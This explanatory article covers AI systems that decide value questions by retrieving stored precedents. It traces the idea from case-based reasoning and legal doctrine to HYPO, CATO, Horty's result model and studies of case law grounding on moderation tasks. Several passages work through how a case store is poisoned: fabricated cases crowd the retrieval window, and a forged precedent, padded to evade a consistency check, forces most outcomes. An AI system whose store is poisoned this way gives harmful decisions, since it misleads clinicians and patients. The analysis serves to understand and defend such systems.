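# Deciding Value Questions by Retrieved Precedent, and How Such Systems Are Poisoned

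## What is deciding by precedent, and why would an AI system do it?

Deciding by precedent means settling a new case by finding a similar earlier one and following the decision made then. The earlier case, with its facts and recorded decision, is the precedent. English and American courts have a duty to decide this way. Doctors, loan officers and ethics committees do it more loosely, when someone asks what the hospital or the bank did last time.

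Some AI systems decide by precedent, using a database of cases called the case store. Each case has a label, the decision recorded for it, such as "approve" or "deny". When a new question arrives, the system looks up the few stored cases most like it and bases its answer on them. Nobody has to write a complete set of rules in advance. But anything that changes the store can change the answers, and these systems usually add to their own stores as they run.

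### The four steps

The method, which researchers call case-based reasoning, is older than language models. It grew out of Roger Schank's work at Yale on how one situation reminds people of another. The first such program, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS (1983), answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) described the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain.

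To retrieve a past case, the system works out which features of the new problem matter, gathers plausible matches from the store and picks the best. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a physician who remembers a patient from two weeks earlier. The memory helps if the two patients share important symptoms, but not if they share only hair colour.

Reuse can be as simple as copying the old label onto the new case. If the two cases differ in ways that affect the answer, the system has to adapt the old solution.

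In the revision step, someone tests the proposed solution by applying it in the real world, putting it to an expert, or running it through a simulation, and repairs it if it fails. Aamodt and Plaza point out that this step usually happens outside the system and can be slow. A medical treatment, for example, may take from a few hours to several months to show whether it worked. They add that the system may store the case in the meantime, but must mark it as not yet evaluated.

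Finally the system retains the solved case, filing it so that later searches will find it. This step turns the system's output into its future input. Write $S_t$ for the store at the time of request $x_t$, and $N_k(x_t, S_t)$ for the $k$ stored cases nearest to that request. Then the decision and the next store are

$$d_t = f\big(x_t,\ N_k(x_t, S_t)\big), \qquad S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \{(x_t, d_t)\}.$$

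The decision $d_t$ is now available as a precedent for every later request. Neither formula depends on whether $d_t$ was right. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, counted the constant change in a case-based reasoner's knowledge as a strength because the system can exploit past successes and avoid past failures. That is true as long as the revision step can distinguish successes from failures.

### Finding the nearest cases

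In early systems the builders often chose by hand the features on which to compare cases. Current systems mostly compare text. An embedding model, which is a neural network trained for the purpose, turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Its developers train it so that passages with related meanings get vectors that point in nearly the same direction. A common measure of how near two vectors $a$ and $b$ are is the cosine of the angle between them:

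$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

A cosine of 1 means that two passages' vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine near 0 usually means that the passages are mostly unrelated. In a toy example with two numbers per passage, suppose a request about a threatened spouse has the vector (3, 4) and an old case about a threatened colleague has (4, 3). Their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. An old case about parking permits, at (4, −3), has a cosine of 0 with the request.

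The system computes the vectors for the whole store ahead of time. When a request comes in, the system computes one vector for the request, ranks the stored cases by cosine similarity to that vector, and takes the top $k$, where $k$ is the retrieval window.

A simple system then takes a vote among the $k$ labels. A system built on a language model instead copies the text of the $k$ cases into the model's prompt, next to the new request, and has the model write an answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and people use it far more often to look up facts than to settle questions of value. Adding, editing or deleting text in the store can change the answers without any change to the model. This is convenient for the owner, but it also lets anyone else who can write to the store change the answers.

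A high cosine similarity shows that two passages are close in topic and wording, but not that they are alike in the respect that should decide the matter. "He named her" and "he named nobody" can have very similar vectors, although the difference may matter a great deal. Legal theorists have tried to say which factors two cases must share before one governs the other, but an embedding model contains no such theory.

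### Terms from the law

Lawyers have had centuries to work out what to do with old decisions, and a few of their terms are useful for case stores too. The doctrine of precedent goes by the Latin name *stare decisis*, standing by things decided. The common law, the tradition of England and the United States, has an especially strong version of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* sets it out, later courts must follow earlier decisions even where the earlier court got the law wrong. (Why a past decision should carry any weight merely because someone made it remains in dispute among philosophers.)

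A precedent is binding if a court must follow it where it applies, as a lower court must follow the court above it. It is persuasive if the court can choose whether to follow it, as with a ruling from another country.

A court that does not want to follow a binding precedent can distinguish it by pointing to a relevant difference in the new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the law of trusts. A court has ruled that someone who received trust property for nothing, through a trustee's breach of duty, must give it back. A later court may let a recipient keep the property because she had relied on it in the meantime, for example as security for a loan. The later, narrower ruling must keep all the factors of the old one, add at least one more, and still produce the old result on the old facts.

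A court can go further and overrule a precedent, declaring it wrong and no longer binding. Only some courts have this power, and those that can overrule their own decisions generally require a stronger reason than ordinary disagreement, for example that the earlier decision was plainly wrong.

A plain case store has none of these mechanisms. Its precedents are persuasive at most, because nothing compels a language model to follow the cases in its prompt. A full committee's considered ruling and a trainee's hurried note can appear side by side and look equally authoritative. The system will keep retrieving a decision the committee has repudiated until somebody deletes or marks it.

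### Why use precedents for questions of value?

The case for precedents starts from the trouble with written principles. Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's advisory system whether to break a patient's confidence to warn someone at risk. The General Medical Council's *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others* gives UK doctors a written answer. If a patient has refused consent, a doctor may still disclose in exceptional cases where silence could expose other people to death or serious harm. The benefit of disclosing must outweigh both the patient's and the public's interest in confidentiality.

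This rule clearly covers a patient who describes a plan to kill a named person tonight, but other cases are less clear. Preventing serious crime is one ground for disclosure, yet the General Medical Council concedes that there is no agreed definition of "serious crime". In the government examples it cites, crimes with substantial financial gain or loss are serious, while fraud with a less substantial loss is usually not serious enough. The doctor has to decide how much money separates the two.

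The considerations also conflict. The doctor must weigh the harm to others from silence against the harm to the patient from disclosure and the damage to trust in the profession if people come to think that doctors don't keep confidences. The guidance lists these factors without assigning them weights, and it is hard to see how any list could assign them.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that this vagueness is intrinsic to any attempt to guide future behaviour by rules or principles, including in AI. Its main example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles. Anthropic's researchers tried replacing the list with a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. This worked surprisingly well, and the resulting model was better at detecting harmful content than one trained on human ratings.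 But more specific principles gave the researchers better control over the particular behaviours they targeted. A model given only the general principle interprets "good for humanity" according to what its training data associates with the phrase, which its developers cannot easily predict.

A set of decided cases clarifies value words such as "fairness" by showing how they are used, and Caputo expects this to make decisions more predictable. He also grants that a model still needs some prior understanding of fairness to see what is fair about the cases. So precedents reduce, but don't remove, the dependence on the model's own reading of value words.

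The other argument is that people who disagree about fundamentals often agree about what to do, as Sunstein (1994) observed in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*. Some people want to protect endangered species out of a duty to nature, some for the stability of ecosystems, and some because an obscure plant may yield a medicine, but they can all vote for the same protection. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. People can also agree on a principle and disagree about how it applies. Nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, for example, but they still disagree about abortion. Sunstein (1995) adds in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when the participants in a legal dispute disagree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

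In a well-known example from medical ethics, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin saw the eleven members of the US national commission on research with human subjects usually agree on their recommendations, even quite detailed ones, but not on the principles behind them. Toulmin worked on the commission's staff, and a National Academies chapter on public moral discourse reports his observation. A group like this could fill a case store with its decisions long before it could agree on the principles for a constitution.

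Sunstein's argument gives this approach only limited support. He writes mainly about judges, who agree on a result and on a modest, low-level reason for it. A store that holds only labels records the result without the reason. And one commission's experience does not establish that the public will agree on hard cases.

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a procedure for AI, intended to complement written principles. They collected 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI system, many of them from an online legal advice forum. In six workshops, twenty legal experts discussed which style of answer suited each question, from outright refusal to specific advice, and what facts would change their minds. For a question from a mobile game company, one such fact was whether any of the players were minors. A language model (GPT-4) then wrote variations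 on the questions by changing such facts, and the team planned to have members of the public judge the answers. Each finished entry contains a case and a judgement of which answers are appropriate to it. The entries are stored outside the model, so a community can move them to a different one.

This was a proposal that gave worked examples of how to build the store but did not measure whether it improves decisions. Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, who co-wrote it, also proposed a related method, case law grounding, in 2023. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) places both within a wider programme of applying legal methods to AI, and treats them as one of several ways to guide a system when the written rules don't cover a case.

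### One request at the hospital

Suppose the hospital has loaded 400 past decisions of its ethics committee into the store. Each has a paragraph of facts, a one-line reason and a label, "warn" or "keep confidence". The retrieval window is five decisions.

A doctor writes in. A patient has said that his former partner will pay for leaving him, and he has hit her before. He refuses to let anyone tell her. The mental health team has promised to contact him, but the doctor has no phone number for the former partner and wonders about calling the police. (The bare outline follows an advice case in the MDU's *Disclosure in the public interest*, from a UK organisation that advises doctors.)

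The system retrieves the five nearest cases. Three are labeled "warn" and two are labeled "keep confidence". In the closest case, a patient had threatened a colleague by name, and the doctor phoned the colleague. In one of the "keep confidence" cases, the patient was angry in general and named nobody.

The language model then reuses the retrieved cases. Its draft follows the closest case and distinguishes the one about general fury, because this patient has a particular person in mind and a history of violence towards her. The draft also adapts the old solution because there is no number to ring. It recommends informing the police and telling them only what they need to know.

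The hospital's data guardian then approves or corrects each draft, in line with the General Medical Council's advice that doctors consult a data guardian or a similar expert with no direct part in the case. Aamodt and Plaza's scheme is harder to apply to questions of value at this step. Their examples included diagnosing heart failure and loading aircraft parts into an industrial oven, where people can eventually check the answer against the results. If the police visit and nothing happens, the warning may have saved the woman, or she may never have been in danger. Even someone who knew which was true would still have to judge whether the breach of confidence was worth it. The only available check is the guardian's opinion, which may be influenced by having just read the system's draft.

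The data guardian approves, and the system retains the case as number 401, labelled "warn". When the next request about a violent former partner arrives, the system will probably retrieve this case ahead of the one about the colleague.

Over many such requests the store can go wrong in two ways. The first is drift, a gradual change in what the precedents support that happens without an attacker or any false records. Say the early "warn" cases all involved a named victim and a weapon. Then the system recommends a warning where there is a named victim and a history of violence but no weapon, and the data guardian agrees. Some months later it cites the previous batch to recommend a warning where there is a named victim and a threat but no history of violence, and later still it recommends one for an angry remark about a sister. Each new case differs only slightly from the nearest precedent,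 but after two years the store supports breaking confidence over remarks that the original committee would have let pass.

The other is poisoning, which means deliberately putting false or slanted records into a store to change later decisions. Suppose a manager who fears lawsuits over breached confidences has access to the form that wards use to submit closed cases. The manager makes up six cases about threatened former partners, words them the way doctors word such requests, and labels them all "keep confidence". If those six are the closest matches to the next real request, five of them fill the five places in the retrieval window. The language model then gets five invented precedents for keeping the confidence, and none of the committee's real decisions appear in the prompt.

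## When are two cases alike enough for one to bind the other?

Retrieval by text similarity finds cases that resemble the new one, but it doesn't test whether their decisions should govern it. Researchers in AI and law have been building tests for this since the 1980s. Their programs describe each case by a short list of factors, each favoring one side, and compare the lists.

Six factors are enough to show how this works at the hospital. Three favour disclosure: the threatened harm is serious, the patient has identified a particular person, and the harm is imminent. Three favour silence: the patient objects, someone has promised him confidentiality, and the harm is speculative. The notation {serious, identified; objects} describes a case with only these three factors, listing those for disclosure before the semicolon and those for silence after it.

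The case of the doctor who asked about the threatened former partner is {serious, identified; objects, speculative}. The harm counts as speculative because the patient has said only that the former partner "will pay."

### Citing, distinguishing and answering

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO in the 1980s to argue about trade secrets using about thirty stored cases. It was the first legal program to reason from actual precedents, according to *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006). HYPO's features, called dimensions, vary by degree. One is the number of times the plaintiff disclosed the supposed secret, and the claim is strongest with no disclosures and far weaker with many.

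Given a new case, HYPO works out which dimensions apply, retrieves precedents that share some of them, and sorts the precedents by how closely they match. One precedent is more "on point" than another if it shares all the dimensions that the other shares with the new case, plus at least one more. HYPO then picks the best precedents for each side and writes an argument in three moves.

Suppose the ethics committee once chose to disclose on {serious, identified; objects} and to keep silent on {serious; objects, speculative}. The side for disclosure cites the first decision, which shares three factors with the doctor's case. The opponent distinguishes that decision because the harm there was not speculative, and cites the second as a counterexample, which also shares three factors with the doctor's case. In the last move, the side for disclosure distinguishes the counterexample because the patient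 there had not identified anyone.

Neither precedent is more on point, since each shares a factor with the new case that the other lacks. If the committee had also kept silent in a case with all four of the doctor's factors, that decision would trump the one for disclosure. HYPO can also test an argument with hypothetical cases, making one fact more extreme and checking which side gains.

HYPO gives each side its best argument but leaves the decision to the reader. Rissland and her co-authors point out that the rule of deciding similar cases similarly doesn't specify how to determine similarity, which can depend on one's viewpoint and desired outcome.

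CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley built in the 1990s to teach law students, replaced dimensions with simpler factors. It also added a hierarchy linking the factors to the legal reasons behind them, so the program could generate arguments about whether a difference between two cases matters. At the hospital, "identified" and "imminent" might both come under the reason "a warning could prevent the harm". If an opponent objects that the harm was imminent in the precedent but isn't now, the reply is that the patient has identified his victim, so a warning could still prevent it. The opponent could use the same hierarchy to argue that the difference is important.

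In a controlled experiment, CATO taught students the basic skills of arguing with cases as well as an accomplished human instructor did. Aleven also found that CATO's and HYPO's criteria for picking relevant cases helped predict how courts would decide. Neither test was about ethics, and a system can accurately predict a court's decision even when the court is wrong.

### When a precedent forces the outcome

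A system that decides by precedent needs a rule for when a past case settles a new one. The philosopher John Horty proposed a strict rule in 2011, called the result model. If a side won a past case, it must also win every later case that is at least as strong for that side. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning, from the Latin for "with stronger reason".

With factors, "at least as strong" has an exact meaning. The new case must have all the factors that favoured the winner in the precedent, and it may have more. It must have no opposing factors beyond those that the winner overcame. Let $A_c$ be the factors for the winner in precedent $c$ and $B_c$ the factors against, and define $A_x$ and $B_x$ in the same way for a new case $x$. The precedent forces the same outcome in $x$ when

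$$A_c \subseteq A_x \quad\text{and}\quad B_x \subseteq B_c .$$

A program can check whether a precedent binds a new case by listing the relevant differences between the two. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* works out this approach in detail. In the simplest form of distinguishing, the precedent doesn't force the outcome if any difference favours the side that lost the earlier case.

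Since each of the six factors is either present or absent, there are $2^6 = 64$ possible fact situations. This count includes a few odd combinations, such as a harm that is both imminent and speculative. The table shows in how many of these situations a genuine decision to disclose would require disclosure, and in how many a false one would. The false one records that the committee disclosed even though the harm was speculative, the patient objected and someone had promised him confidentiality. The numbers in brackets show how many ways a new case can vary on each factor and still fall under the precedent.

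| Factor | Genuine "disclose" on {serious, identified; objects} | False "disclose" on {serious; objects, promise, speculative} |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | must be present (1) | must be present (1) |
| Identified | must be present (1) | present or absent (2) |
| Imminent | present or absent (2) | present or absent (2) |
| Objects | present or absent (2) | present or absent (2) |
| Promise | must be absent (1) | present or absent (2) |
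| Speculative | must be absent (1) | present or absent (2) |
| Product | 4 | 32 |

If there are $m$ possible factors for the winning side, and the precedent has $p$ of them along with $q$ factors against, it forces the outcome in $2^{(m-p)+q}$ situations. This is $2^{1+1} = 4$ for the genuine decision and $2^{2+3} = 32$ for the false one. So the weaker the winner's case was, the more situations the precedent forces. A "disclose" decision with no factors in its favour and all three against it would force the outcome in all 64.

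In the doctor's case, the harm is speculative, so the genuine decision doesn't require disclosure and the question stays open. The false decision requires disclosure in every case of serious harm, including this one.

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, call a precedent a landmark if the other cases in the store don't already force its outcome. They prove that the landmarks alone determine everything the store forces. In the example, all 4 situations under the genuine decision are also among the 32, so the false decision is now a landmark and the genuine one is redundant. They also prove that adding cases never cancels an outcome the store already forces, so the hospital can't undo the effect of a false precedent by adding honest ones. It has to remove the false precedent or adopt a rule that ranks it below the others.

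Half of the possible situations may not be half of the hospital's requests, since some situations are much more common than others. A language model that reads five retrieved cases also doesn't apply the result model unless someone builds it in. The count of 32 measures how far one false decision reaches when a system treats precedents as strictly binding. The Dutch national police have used one such system, based on a version of the result model, to help staff classify fraudulent web shops.

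Horty's other model, the reason model, also uses the earlier court's reason for its decision. *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, by Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026), describes that reason as the set of factors the judge considered sufficient to outweigh those on the other side. Suppose the committee disclosed on {serious, identified; objects} and wrote that the seriousness of the harm was enough by itself. Then the decision ranks "serious" above "objects" whether or not the patient has identified anyone, so it forces the outcome in 8 situations instead of 4. A store that records only labels can't support this inference. But if a store does record reasons, a forger can make a precedent bind more cases by rewriting a single sentence, without changing the facts or the label.

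### When precedents contradict each other

The committee's decision to keep silent on {serious; objects, speculative} is still in the store, and by the same counting rule it forces silence in 4 situations. Before the forgery, the two genuine decisions determined the outcome in 8 situations, 4 each way, and left 56 open.

The false decision to disclose conflicts with the decision to keep silent when the harm is serious and speculative, the patient objects, and neither "identified" nor "imminent" is present. In the two situations that fit this description, one with a promise of confidentiality and one without, the store now forces both disclosure and silence. Of the other 62 situations, it forces disclosure in 30, silence in 2, and neither in the remaining 30.

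Van Woerkom and colleagues call a store inconsistent if there is any situation in which it forces both outcomes. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, but the hospital's case store still gives clear answers in 32 situations after the false decision is added. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* makes this precise for a generalised version of the reason model that Horty had suggested, deriving consistent obligations from a store that contradicts itself. The hospital's system can therefore go on working after a forgery, but most of the clear answers it gives are the forger's.

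In the two contested situations, the facts alone can't decide the case. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff and another requires a decision for the defendant. Courts resolve such conflicts by considering which court decided each precedent and when, and *When Precedents Clash* (2024) includes both factors in a formal model. A case store could resolve conflicts the same way if it recorded who made each decision.

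One safeguard is to refuse any new case that would make a consistent store inconsistent. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines precedential constraint this way for courts. The rule would have caught the forgery above, but only because the forgery contradicted an earlier decision in which the committee had kept silent about a serious harm.

A careful forger could still avoid the contradiction by adding one factor. A false "disclose" on {serious, identified; objects, promise, speculative} contradicts neither genuine decision, yet it forces disclosure in 16 situations, including the doctor's. The rule also favours whichever case arrived first, so if a forged case is already in the store, the check will reject the honest decisions that conflict with it.

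Another approach is to admit contradictory cases and settle them by majority. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, used American records of whether defendants reoffended to compare three ways of handling past cases with the same features but different outcomes. Averaged over its settings, their case-based program predicted reoffending correctly 49% of the time when they kept the contradictory cases, 57% when they removed them, and 64% when they gave each set of cases with the same features its majority outcome.

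On a simulated dataset about welfare claims, the majority rule again did best, but removal did worse than keeping everything because it sometimes left the program with hardly any cases. These results concern accidental errors in factual records, whereas a forger who can submit several copies of a case can create the majority.

### Do real decisions follow the rule?

The result model would be of little use if real decisions constantly violated it. To measure how often they do, Van Woerkom and colleagues treated the rows of several datasets as precedents. For each dataset, they computed the share of cases whose recorded outcome no other case contradicts by *a fortiori* reasoning. For numerical features such as age, they used logistic regression to decide which outcome higher values favoured and which outcome lower values favoured.

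| Dataset | What the outcome records | Cases | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | whether the person reoffended within two years | 5,873 | 8.1% |
| COMPAS, age and prior offences only, relabelled | a simple written rule for predicting reoffending | 907 | 100% |
| Dutch tort law | a formula for when a wrongdoer must pay damages | 1,024 | 98.6% |
| Fictional welfare benefit | a formula for who is eligible | 99,988 | 48.5% |
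| Welfare benefit, three features removed | a simplified formula | 96,348 | 100% |

The dataset comes from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending. The outcomes in this dataset aren't decisions, so the 8.1% is less damaging to the model than it looks. If an older woman with a clean record reoffends, her case sets no precedent for the people who come after her. When the researchers relabelled a reduced version of the data by a rule that predicts reoffending for, among others, the youngest people and those with more than three prior offences, the contradictions disappeared.

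A few unusual cases caused most of the trouble. One was a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences and a minor charge, who reoffended. The result model then requires the same outcome for everyone whose features all point at least as strongly towards reoffending, which was about 85% of the dataset. A 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences who did not reoffend forced the opposite outcome in 4,036 cases. Nobody had planted either record, but each, like the false "disclose", pairs an outcome with facts that point strongly the other way. A single data-entry mistake could have the same effect.

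The welfare data failed for another reason. The result model works only if each feature always favours the same side, and distance to the hospital doesn't. The imaginary benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital, and a long distance counts in favour of the claim if the spouse is an outpatient but against it if the spouse is an inpatient. Once the researchers removed distance, type of patient and sex, and simplified the formula to match, every case was consistent.

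Factors in ethics can change sides in the same way. A patient's objection normally counts against disclosure. But if he objects because he doesn't want the woman he has threatened to be on her guard, the objection makes the threat more believable and so counts in favor of disclosure. The result model can't capture this unless someone splits "objects" into two factors.

None of these datasets contains ethics committee decisions. Even the tort labels come from a formula a researcher wrote to represent the law, not from judges. The high scores therefore show that the model suits outcomes that follow a rule with fixed directions, but they don't measure how often a real committee contradicts itself. The usual assumption is that stored cases are consistent with one another, which Rotolo and colleagues consider unrealistic even for courts.

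### Programs that compared moral cases

Ashley and Bruce McLaren applied these methods to ethics in Truth-Teller (1995), a program that took pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and explained how they were alike and how they differed. According to Rissland and colleagues, its explanations were comparable to those of undergraduates. That result shows the program could compare two cases sensibly, but it is little evidence that it would pick the right precedent out of hundreds.

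McLaren's later program SIROCCO had to search for relevant material. Given a problem in engineering ethics, it retrieved past cases and ethical principles to help the user evaluate the problem, but the user made the judgement. McLaren tested the program with and without its knowledge of past cases, and found that past decisions helped to specify what general principles meant. For instance, an engineer may accept that public safety comes first but still need examples to see what that principle requires when a client wants a report kept secret.

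MoralDM, which Morteza Dehghani and colleagues published in 2009, made the decision itself. *Legal, Ethical, Customizable Artificial Intelligence* (Blass, 2018) describes how the program translates a dilemma from English into formal logic, then combines general reasoning with comparisons to dilemmas that already have answers. It is meant to reach the decision that people would.

The comparisons use structure mapping, a theory of analogy by the psychologist Dedre Gentner. The program lines up two cases by the relations between the people and events in them. "The patient threatened his wife, and the doctor knew" matches "the tenant threatened his landlord, and the nurse knew" because the people in both sentences have the same roles. A sentence in which the wife threatened the patient matches less well because the roles are reversed, a difference that a comparison of wording can miss because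 the words are nearly the same.

The original MoralDM compared each new dilemma with every solved one. Blass and Kenneth Forbus changed it to merge similar cases into generalisations, which keep what the cases have in common and record how often each fact occurred. The new version's judgements were closer to people's than judgements based on the separate cases, but closeness to people's judgements is the right measure only if those people judged well.

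Blass also gives the example of "Jim threw rocks at Bob" and "Jim threw crumpled paper at Bob." The two sentences have the same structure, and only someone who knows that rocks hurt can see the moral difference. Blass and Forbus tried to supply such knowledge through short everyday stories. Current language models have far more of it, but they may not use it when comparing two cases.

### Does likeness need a principle?

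HYPO's dimensions, CATO's hierarchy and the hospital's six factors all came from people who already had a view about what matters. The main philosophical objection to reasoning by analogy starts from the need for such a view. Any two cases are alike in endless ways and different in endless others, so someone who says that one governs the other must have a principle that picks out the relevant likenesses. The principle, rather than the analogy, then seems to decide the case. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin conclude that there is no distinctive method of legal analogy. In their view, a judge who claims to use one is either applying a rule or going by intuition.

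Caputo connects this dispute with AI and recalls an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A father takes off his hat before entering a church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from the act alone what to copy. It might matter which hand his father used, or how quickly he did it.

Hart thought that the boy needs a rule. His critic Ronald Dworkin thought that the boy needs to understand the value the custom serves, because the customs that serve a value can change or even reverse. Some believers show piety by covering their heads in prayer, and others by uncovering them. A program given only these examples would treat them as contradictory.

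Dworkin's ideal judge therefore drafts candidate principles before reading the precedents. The judge then discards any that don't fit most of the important precedents or don't state a principle of justice. From those that remain, the judge chooses the one that shows the community's whole legal record in its best moral light.

The hospital's precedents leave room for this sort of choice. The decision to disclose on {serious, identified; objects} fits equally well with the principle that people should get a warning if they can act on it and the principle that the hospital should help to prevent serious violence. Suppose a patient says he will stab a stranger on a train, and names nobody. There is no one to warn, so the first principle gives little reason to break his confidence, while the second gives a strong reason to call the police. His case is {serious; objects}, which the genuine precedents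 do not decide.

Sunstein accepts much of the objection. He says, as Caputo quotes him, that analogy needs "a theory of relevant similarities and differences" and can't produce one by itself. But he denies that the theory must be general, and thinks firm judgements about particular cases deserve priority over general principles. A judge states a modest principle that explains a few decisions, tests it against others, and revises it until the principle and the decisions cohere. Sunstein thinks this coherence may be the only test of truth in law.

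Sunstein also argues that general principles constrain judges less than analogies do. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a woman against her will. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination. Sunstein thinks the opinion actually rested on a sweeping idea of public welfare, which Holmes never tested against more modest principles that could also explain the earlier cases.

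This example supports Sunstein only in part. It shows that a grand principle can lead to a terrible result, but the vaccination precedent didn't stop Holmes. Explaining why vaccination was a bad analogy requires a principle, even if a narrow one, about what the state may do to a person's body. Caputo reports that Sunstein conceded in later work that his replies don't fully settle how to choose among the possible analogies, and that some theory is necessary.

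In the result model, that theory can be as small as a list of factors and the side each one favours, with no weights. The weighing comes from the precedents. For example, the decision to disclose on {serious, identified; objects} establishes that the first two factors together outweigh the patient's objection. People who could never agree on a theory of confidentiality might well agree on such a list. The objection is therefore right that likeness presupposes a view about relevance, but that view need not settle the cases in advance.

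A small theory also settles few cases. The two genuine decisions left 56 of the 64 situations open. With 20 factors there would be more than a million situations, and no committee could decide enough cases to cover them. In the open cases someone has to judge whether a speculative harm to an identified woman is more like one precedent or the other, and the list alone doesn't help with that. Some researchers in AI and law have tried to use values to decide such cases. Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor, for example, treated past cases as evidence of which values courts prefer over others, and decided new cases to fit those preferences as well as possible. This moves the method some way towards Dworkin's approach.

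Caputo finds the same gap in Feng and colleagues' case repositories. He objects that letting legal experts name the facts that matter builds in their biases and narrows the range of views. He also says nobody can fully predict how a model will extrapolate from the stored cases to a new one.

Caputo proposes to drop the experts' list. A language model would generate varied cases, members of the public would discuss and decide them, and their decisions would show which similarities matter. In one version, people first choose general principles, and the system then shows the same case to people who chose different ones. If they agree about the case, they have reached what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Caputo also wants the public to debate which kinds of analogy to permit, much as Congress can pass a law to correct a court that has extended its precedents in the wrong direction.

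He presents these as ideas for experiments and reports no results. The proposal would let more people help decide what matters. But the model that generates the variations determines which details vary. If it changes the victim's age in a hundred cases and never includes a promise of confidentiality, the public will have no chance to say that promises matter.

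## Do retrieved precedents give better decisions than written rules?

Nearly all the testing so far has used social media posts. In these tests, systems that follow retrieved precedents have usually matched a group's own decisions better than systems that follow its written rules. But the group's decisions may be wrong. When one team of researchers judged the posts themselves instead of taking the group's decisions as correct, precedents and rules performed about equally well.

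The most direct comparison comes from case law grounding. In this method, a person or a language model judges whether each retrieved case applies, without a list of factors drawn up in advance.

### The three steps

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested a version in which the system first retrieves the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new case's.

The decision-maker then marks each of the 15 cases as a precedent or as not applicable. A case is a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision. It doesn't apply if a critical difference makes the argument for that decision invalid. Two cases can differ critically and still get the same decision, for instance when one involves a child and the other an adult. The decision-maker doesn't have to give reasons for the marks.

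Finally, the program takes the most common decision among the marked cases. If someone marks seven of the 15 retrieved comments as precedents, and moderators had removed five of those, the program removes the new comment. If the marked cases split evenly, the program follows the closest one. If the person marks none, it follows the closest of the 15, even though the person judged that none of them was a precedent.

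When a language model marks which past decisions are relevant, it sees the new comment next to one past comment at a time. Its instructions are looser than the ones for people, since a past decision counts as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one. The prompt also includes the past decision, so a model that already leans towards removal could mark only the removals as relevant.

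### Precedents against guidelines

Chen and Zhang compared this method with written rules on two tasks. One was deciding whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities: Games, Coronavirus and AmItheAsshole, where users describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The 35 participants frequented those communities. The other task was rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. They recruited 60 paid online workers for this task, one group who had been targets of toxic posts and another who had only seen them.

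Each participant judged ten cases using either the retrieved precedents or the written rules. In the Reddit task, the rules were the community's published guidelines, and the right answer was what its moderators had done. In the toxicity task, the rules came from the instructions given to an earlier set of raters, and the right answer was the average rating from those raters in the same group, rounded to a whole number. The researchers also ran both tasks on a language model, GPT-4 Turbo.

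The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using precedents instead of rules. The p-value in brackets is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but never targeted | 16.7 (p = 0.010) | 23.6 (p = 0.004) |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | 19.1 (p = 0.019) | 20.8 (p = 0.006) |
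| Coronavirus | 23.3 (p = 0.045) | 23.9 (p = 0.011) |
| Games | 16.0 (p = 0.029) | 32.9 (p = 0.006) |
| AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (p = 0.721) | 10.6 (p = 0.229) |

The gains are large, but the samples for people were small. The Coronavirus result rests on one batch of ten comments, the Games result on 20 and the AmItheAsshole result on 30. A p-value of 0.045 from ten comments, in a study that made five comparisons, is weak evidence by itself. Four groups on two tasks all moved the same way, for both people and the model, which is more persuasive.

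### Why the precedents had to be binding

Participants who worked from precedents gave two answers for each case. One was the result of a vote based on how they marked the precedents, and the other was their own final decision, which they could make however they liked. In the four groups where the vote beat the written guidelines, participants' own decisions did not beat the guidelines by a statistically significant amount, even though they had just read and marked the 15 precedents used in the vote.

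This is probably because marking a precedent and deciding a case are different tasks. A regular reader of Games may find a joke harmless and still see that it resembles five jokes the moderators removed. The vote turns those marks into a removal. If the same reader decided the case directly, they would go by personal taste and keep the joke. Chen and Zhang ask people to mark cases for a similar reason, which is that comparing facts leaves less room for personal preference than judging the new case directly.

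They didn't test this explanation. They compared the votes and the free decisions with the written rules, but reported no direct test of the votes against the free decisions. Some of the gain may come from retrieval alone, since the program follows the nearest case even when a participant rejects all 15 cases.

The pattern reversed on AmItheAsshole, where people's own decisions after reading the precedents beat the guidelines by 20.0 points (p = 0.020), while the vote made no significant difference. Chen and Zhang suspect this has to do with the moderators' leniency in doubtful cases, such as stories that look made up, but they had too few results to check.

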